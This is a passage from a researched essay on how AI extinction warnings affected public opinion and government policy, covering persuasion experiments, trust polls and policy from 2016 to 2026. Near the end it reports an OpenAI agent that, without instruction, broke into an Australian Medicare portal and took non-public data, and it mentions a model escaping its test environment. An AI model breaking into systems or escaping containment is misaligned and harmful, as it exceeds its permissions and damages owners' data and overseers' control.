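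It also fits Hovland and Weiss's main finding, that readers reject a source they distrust. But a reader of the Observatory's first test warned that, in the unweighted data, 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A conservative sample might have trusted Fox and rejected CNN.

The outlets also carried different material. The CNBC, CNN and *Time* items featured professors or well-known people, and longer articles tended to do better than shorter ones. The two *Time* pieces suggest how much the material can matter. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, while the other, co-written by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised it by about 4. The Fox video raised the average estimate as much as *The Economist* did, although the researchers suspect that a few viewers with very large changes pulled up the Fox average.

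### Old warnings, new viewers

Hawking died in 2018, so the people who watched him in December 2022 saw a warning that was at least four years old, and it still impressed them. Yet before seeing their item, only about 7% of participants had named AI as a likely cause of extinction, even though Hawking and Musk had made headlines for years by saying so. The old warnings could therefore persuade people who paid attention to them, but most people had either never come across them or had forgotten them.

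ChatGPT was already out by then, and it may have made viewers more willing to believe Hawking than they would have been in 2014. Comparing the two tests gives a rough check. ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old in December, and by April at least 80% of each group had heard of it. If familiarity with ChatGPT made warnings much more convincing, the items shown in April should have done clearly better. They averaged between 41% and 43%, compared with 40% in December.

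Samples of this size could miss a real improvement of several points, the items were different, and the April test had no Dutch participants. Still, the comparison shows no sign that people became much easier to persuade that winter. If timing explains the breakthrough, the reason may be mostly that people encountered the subject more often.

### Russell's essay and the experts

AI researchers know their colleagues' reputations, so they may be more sensitive than the public to who is speaking. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Most were academics. Each rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random.

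One passage came from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which was then about ten years old. Another came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner vividly describes the near future. The fourth, a *Wired* article that mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI, was the baseline.

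Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four, but none of the passages measurably changed what they believed. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance.

The survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups' final answers is 1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/22), or roughly 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is somewhat more sensitive, but it would still detect only a considerable change. Agreement with some statements also had little room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

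Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of participants knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for Russell's point about machines trying to stay in operation and acquire resources. People who knew the concept were a little less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but reading an excerpt from Russell's own essay had no measurable effect. The correlation may partly arise because researchers who think the danger is remote see no reason to read about it. Before the reading, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

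None of the four passages was by a founder of deep learning, so the survey can't show whether Hinton or Bengio would have done better than Russell. Field cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine-learning researchers.

### Tests of the message alone

The largest experiments on extinction warnings left the speaker out. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms such as biased decisions, five about benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups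 would differ only in what they read about.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is about the same as one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had a proper comparison group, so unlike the Observatory, they can attribute the change to the headlines.

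An extinction warning can therefore have some effect without a famous messenger. The effect was small, though, and a famous messenger might have increased it.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that people can appreciate both kinds of danger at once.

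In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and ranked only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds.

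The method only ranks the messages, so the extinction messages might have moved people somewhat and still come last. Participants also judged what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, but didn't have to do either. The three extinction messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first reason fits badly with the Observatory's tests, where warnings of extinction made people more concerned. The third fits the timing explanation well. They consider a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected American opinion and policy by showing a nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions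 had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. By this reasoning, people respond to a warning of catastrophe when they have already seen something like it.

A live audience heard a much longer version of the argument in March 2026, when Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a Harvard book talk. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 of the about 180 people present completed matching surveys before and after the event.

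The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answers. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered theirs. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People with more and less prior knowledge had started from similar estimates, so those who knew less didn't simply have more room to rise.

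The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone, and they already put the chance of that far higher than most AI researchers do. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who reported the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt social pressure to raise their estimates. Even so, the difference between newcomers and experts is plausible. If a warning most affects people who have barely heard it before, reaching new people matters more than finding a better speaker for the same audience.

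### Scientist or journalist

The experiment in this field that comes closest to a true messenger test is about electricity. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI and the environment, or no text. Two favourable texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. The two unfavourable ones said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

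Each text came in two versions with nearly identical wording. One credited the information to scientists and linked to a scientific paper, and the other credited a news article and linked to it. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. Those who read no text gave an average rating of 8.5.

| Text | Change when credited to scientists | Change when credited to the news | Difference between messengers |
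|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 | 0.3 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 | 2.1 |

Switching from the favourable text to the unfavourable one changed opinion by about 50 points, while switching the messenger changed it by about 2 points at most. The messenger clearly affected only one outcome, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes for each kind of text, so chance alone would probably produce one such result. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner and colleagues on how households choose their heating, in which the content had a large effect and the choice among four kinds of messenger had none.

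Brodeur and colleagues were much better able than the Observatory to detect an effect. They calculated that they needed at least 394 people in each group to detect a small difference reliably, about eight times as many as saw the Hawking clip.

The unfavourable text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although it was only about electricity. The effect appeared with both scientists and the news as the source. This suggests that an alarming fact about one danger of AI may affect how people see the others.

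The experiment differs from the case of Russell and Hinton. An unnamed scientist lacks Hinton's fame and his history of building the technology. The news article reported scientists' work, so readers may have thought both versions had scientific backing. Neither source was one that most people would reject outright, as Yale students had rejected *Pravda*. The result therefore counts against the idea that a somewhat more authoritative speaker makes a warning much more persuasive. It does not show whether people would respond to a scientist turning against his life's work, which is how the press presented Hinton in 2023.

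### Trust in AI scientists and executives

Public trust in the messengers seems unlikely to have produced the breakthrough. For *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. Respondents regarded AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, these perceptions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more familiar.

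Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found a similar worry in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of 2,519 Americans surveyed in October 2025, 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. People who think AI scientists are careless may trust them less in general, but may also readily believe one who says the field has created something dangerous.

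People trust executives much less. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported in August that 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll from May in which 54% trusted independent scientists a lot or somewhat to make decisions about AI. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes a poll of 1,088 people in which a majority distrusted each of the nine AI leaders named. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, at 65%. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir.

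These figures make it hard to argue that the executives who signed the extinction statement succeeded because people trusted them. On trust alone, an independent professor such as Russell should have been the better messenger. But the pollsters asked whether executives would act responsibly or make good decisions, not whether to believe them when they call their own product dangerous. A driver who distrusts a car company will still take its recall notice seriously. The polls also all date from after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how the public regarded these executives, or AI scientists, in 2015.

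In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested warnings from distrusted executives on small groups of conservative and liberal Americans. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In July they heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

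Before the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which began when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Participants who heard this version no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified. Engagious had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible.

This is the most direct comparison available between a warning based on a person's authority and one based on something an AI system did, and the second worked better. It was not a controlled experiment, because the rewrite also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid with a stronger one about AI being dehumanising. Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for regulation, and it gives no figures for how much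 opinion changed. The result is also weak evidence about Hinton, whose position in 2023 was very different from that of an executive with a product to sell.

The reasons people gave for rejecting the extinction statement in 2023 point the same way. Rethink Priorities asked 342 Americans who disagreed with it to explain why in their own words. Some 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent said that Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. Another recalled writing a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that 39 years had passed. More eminent signatories would not have addressed either objection, though more capable AI might have. But people don't always know their own reasons, and few would admit to being swayed by a famous name.

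### Persuading readers and reaching them

Like Hovland and Weiss's students, the participants in nearly all these studies were a captive audience. Outside a study, a warning first has to reach people. Suppose 3% of the public read an article and it persuades 40% of them, or 1.2% of the public. A more credible author who persuades half the readers would raise that to 1.5%. An author famous enough to get the article onto every front page, so that 30% of the public read it, would raise it to 12% without being any more persuasive.

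The messenger could therefore matter a great deal in a way these experiments could not detect. A news site could test this by adding Hinton's name to a headline for a random half of its visitors and counting how many in each half opened the article. The peak in searches for "AI extinction" when the extinction statement came out may be one sign of this effect.

A warning that reaches many people may have little lasting effect if they forget it. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effects it found lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted name had disappeared within four weeks. Hawking's remarks in 2014 reached a very large audience for a few days, but most of that audience then had little reason to think about AI again. After 2022, people had new reasons to think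 about it every week, even without warnings.

Surveys also pay participants to read one article about AI, without the work, family and other news that compete for a voter's attention. The Hugging Face break-in had been in the news by August 2026, but most people in Engagious' groups first heard about it there. The groups found it alarming as soon as they heard about it.

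## What governments did with the warnings

Officials in Washington and London, unlike most voters, knew the argument about losing control of AI years before ChatGPT. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. One passage describes machines beyond human understanding or control, with people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Kayser-Bril cites American government papers from 2016 that leave out the collapse of society, but *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* includes it and explains why it should hardly affect policy.

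### Washington's answer in 2016

Between May and July 2016, the White House held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. One of them, held with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control. The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers the comments on AI safety.

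The council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that artificial general intelligence was at least decades away. But a footnote gives expert forecasts ranging from 2030 to centuries from now, which is too wide a range to call a consensus.

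The committee also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials could prepare for uncontrollable machines by dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and investing in research on the longer term.

This argument works only if the forecast is right. Research and better security may well be the best policy on either view if dangerous machines are forty years away. But if they are five years away, people who fear them will want limits on what companies can build, and others will object. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led researchers to expect capable machines sooner, which weakened both of the committee's reasons.

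The committee also gave the academics much of what they had asked for in the 2015 letter, which did not propose a law for officials to reject.

The report's account of who was worried gives the messenger explanation some support. The report cited Russell's textbook to explain what AI is, but it traced the fear of extinction to science fiction and to "some influential industry leaders". It attributed to "many researchers" the more optimistic view that AI systems would work as people's helpers and teammates. An official who read only this passage would have thought that the fear came from businessmen rather than scientists. Naming Russell among the worried might not have changed the report's conclusion, though, because he too put superintelligence more than 25 years away when Etzioni surveyed him that year.

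President Obama gave a more political reason in an interview with *Wired*. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes him as saying that most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass people, but were asking, "Well, is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" Monmouth's poll of the previous year supports this, since far more Americans expected AI to harm jobs than worried about a threat to humanity.

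In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin mocked officials for comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing, when he thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that they had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. If so, they made the same choice as the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference.

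### Britain's promise in 2021

The UK government took the danger more seriously. In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It promised to assess long-term safety across departments, monitor progress in AI more closely, and work with national security officials and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

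These promises came near the end of a document mostly about making Britain a "science superpower", and they had no deadline or budget. Ministers did set a date of early 2022 for a white paper on regulation, but they published it more than a year late, in March 2023. It proposed no new regulator and, initially, no new law.

The strategy is the best official evidence that the early warnings had some effect without help from ChatGPT or from Hinton and Bengio. Ministers did not say who had persuaded them. Academics are likelier candidates than executives, since Oxford and Cambridge both had research centres devoted to such risks, but this is a guess. The promise also did not commit the government to anything that a company or a voter might oppose. It shows that officials were aware of the risks and perhaps concerned, but the issue had very little of the salience that leads governments to spend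 money or pass laws.

### The sequence in 2023

Governments moved much faster in 2023, and several of their first steps came before the extinction statement of 30 May.

| Date | Event | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on large AI models | Sunak's government |
| 16 May | A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI | Altman, an IBM executive and the academic Gary Marcus |
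| 24 May | Sunak discusses AI risks in Downing Street | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments | Seven AI companies |
| 25 July | The same Senate subcommittee holds another hearing | Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Federal agencies |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park | 28 countries, the European Union, executives and researchers |
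| 6 December | The Senate holds a forum on "doomsday scenarios" | Russell and other invited experts |

The British taskforce was a response to the new systems, and its announcement named ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearing of 16 May, opened it by playing a recording that sounded like him reading his opening remarks. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. A senator quoting Hawking in 2015 could not have given colleagues a comparable demonstration.

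Company leaders could also raise the subject with the prime minister in person, whereas academics had to rely on ministers reading about it in the newspaper. After Sunak met three company leaders on 24 May, the joint statement mentioned "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. But Sunak had a reason to invite them only because their products had become so important.

By July the Senate subcommittee had heard joint testimony from an academic who had warned early, a founder of deep learning and the head of an AI company, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. Before 2023, senators could not have heard the warning from all three kinds of expert at once, which gives the messenger explanation some support here too.

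### What Russell told the Senate

Russell told the senators in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that language models had until recently been "a moderately useful technology that barely registered in the media". He attributed the change to their scale. A simple model that counts pairs of words produces text that barely resembles English, while ChatGPT generated each word from the previous 3,000 and could write long arguments and computer programs. He also reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought general AI was much closer than they had previously estimated.

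Russell pointed out that the warning was old. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Russell repeated his analogy of the aliens' email, but he was more optimistic than he would be at CogX that September, writing, "Fortunately, humanity is now back in the office."

Russell saw "a window of opportunity to assert human control over AI technology" while the subject held people's attention, an idea close to Kingdon's policy window. He used it to ask for far more than he had in 2014: a new federal agency, licences for AI companies, a register of powerful systems and a right to know whether one is talking to a machine. He also asked for the red lines he would repeat at CogX, including one against AI systems that break into other computers. He answered those who called AI impossible to regulate by saying that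 the United States had far more rules about sandwiches than about AI.

Russell had also advised the European Union on its AI Act. He said large language models had not been "on the legislative radar" when officials drafted it, and that they had to add an entirely new section after ChatGPT appeared. Even with advice from a leading critic of the technology, officials had not provided for the systems that would soon cause widespread alarm. This supports the timing explanation, though the new section covered language models in general, not only the danger of extinction.

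At the December forum, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reduced his case to the principle that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do. He thanked the Senate for engaging with questions "arising from recent advances in AI", again attributing its interest to the technology. He had reason to flatter his hosts, but that doesn't explain why he cited the technology, since he could as easily have credited their foresight or the scientists who had signed the statement.

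### The reasons in the executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

Biden's order of 30 October gave "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" as a reason for the United States to lead. It required companies to report safety tests on any new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold set above the models then in use. Officials had to watch for dangerous abilities, including evading human control through deception. The order did not mention extinction, and most of it dealt with issues such as fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy.

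Two days later, the governments at Bletchley Park, including those of the United States and China, agreed on stronger language. Their declaration recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and listed problems of control among the causes. Neither the order nor the declaration named a scientist or an executive as the reason to act.

This is weaker evidence for timing than it looks. Governments seldom record in official texts who changed their minds, and citing "advancing capabilities" is more dignified than citing a letter signed by Elon Musk. The drafters may also have learned about the capabilities from Hinton, Bengio or the companies. Bletchley's organisers valued eminent scientists, since they chose Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety.

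Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, gave the Associated Press a less formal account of the order. He said Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, a thriller about a rogue AI. The film, Reed said, had added to Biden's worries. In a footnote to his July testimony, Russell had complained that the same film encouraged people to worry about machines becoming conscious. Reed's account is an anecdote told to a reporter, so it is limited evidence, but most of the experiences he described were of things AI could visibly do.

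### Washington changes course in 2025

The attention did not last in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 18 months after Russell told senators about the window of opportunity. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, and both removed the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI models.

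The scientists were still warning about AI, and their standing had never been higher. Hinton had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 and used the occasion to repeat his fears. Bengio's international report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Their eminence was not enough to hold governments' attention.

But the turn is almost as hard to reconcile with the timing explanation. AI systems had become far more capable since 2023, and politicians could see this. Vance concluded that the United States should build the technology faster than its rivals, much as some South Koreans had after AlphaGo's victory.

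The clearest difference was the election of a president whose party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. Voters ranked AI low among their concerns, so they gave him little reason to keep it. In Kingdon's terms, the political conditions had changed while the problem and most of the proposals remained.

Companies had also changed what they asked for. In May 2023 Altman suggested that Congress create an agency to license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". This fits the view that warnings gain traction when company executives support them, although Trump had revoked the order before Altman's 2025 testimony.

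Officials stopped describing the risks as catastrophic but kept some of the work on dangerous capabilities. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 still called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing them for national security risks.

### The Australian breach of 2026

Australia's government was also wary of new rules. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national AI plan, listed reviews of how the law on copyright, health care and medical devices applied to AI.

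Governments became more worried about security in the first half of 2026. An advisory issued under the Protective Security Policy Framework, which covers federal agencies, warned of a "vulnerability storm" and an expected "step change in capability" in the newest models. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* describes a similar warning in June from the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They urged organisations to repair flaws faster because AI was shortening the time attackers needed to exploit them. AI's growing abilities had by then prompted official advice, but not a law.

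On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, without being told to. It was the kind of breach the agencies feared from attackers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one government health body, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

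OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it sent an email at 2.42 am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

The government then acted quickly, announcing a review of its readiness for AI-driven attacks on 24 September. The official reason, according to the prime minister's department's *Terms of Reference*, was "mis-aligned activity" by an unreleased OpenAI model. Researchers had spent years trying to interest governments in misalignment, and officials were now using the term to describe something that had happened to a government computer. Two days later, The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese,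 had repeated his call for global standards after AI agents also hacked American government sites. By the end of the month, the government had ordered departments to review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory safeguards. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that companies would have to disclose security breaches and submit their most advanced models to independent evaluation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose large penalties, and the review also recommended considering whether to make it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Albanese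 called the breach "completely unacceptable" but admitted that its direct implications were minor.

That admission makes the case a better test. The breach killed nobody and is not known to have exposed any patient's records, so the scale of the damage can't explain the response. Ministers reacted to an AI system that had ignored restrictions on its own initiative, and to a company that had taken months to tell them. Russell had asked senators in July 2023 to ban several AI behaviours, including break-ins. The incident appears to have moved the Australian government towards binding rules, which years of argument about hypothetical cases had not done.

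The breach was not the only cause. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that the government had been hardening its rhetoric before the breach and was already preparing AI laws to begin in 2027. The breach may have made those laws stricter, or only given ministers a better way to present them. The officials' review was about cyber security and did not specifically address the danger of extinction. A government can want prompt reports of hacking without believing that AI might end humanity.

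Australia also had less to lose than the United States. The leading AI companies are American, and Australia had already annoyed several technology firms by keeping children under 16 off social media and refusing to relax its copyright law for AI training. It does have a commercial interest in AI, since economists expect data centre construction there to be worth A$150 billion by 2030. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had partners waiting for permission to build, which gave the authorities some power over them. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters that ministers seemed to have decided that local concern about such risks was a reason to act, even if Washington objected.

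The scientists' earlier success probably helped too. Australia had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and by 2026 it had its own AI Safety Institute, following the model Britain and the United States had introduced at the Bletchley summit. The institute took part in the review, and Albanese's government wants it to run the independent tests. So ministers could turn to people who already knew what misalignment meant and had some idea how to look for it.

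The rules are not yet in place. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review asked officials only to consider a reporting requirement and set no starting date. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but the mandatory safeguards will require legislation.
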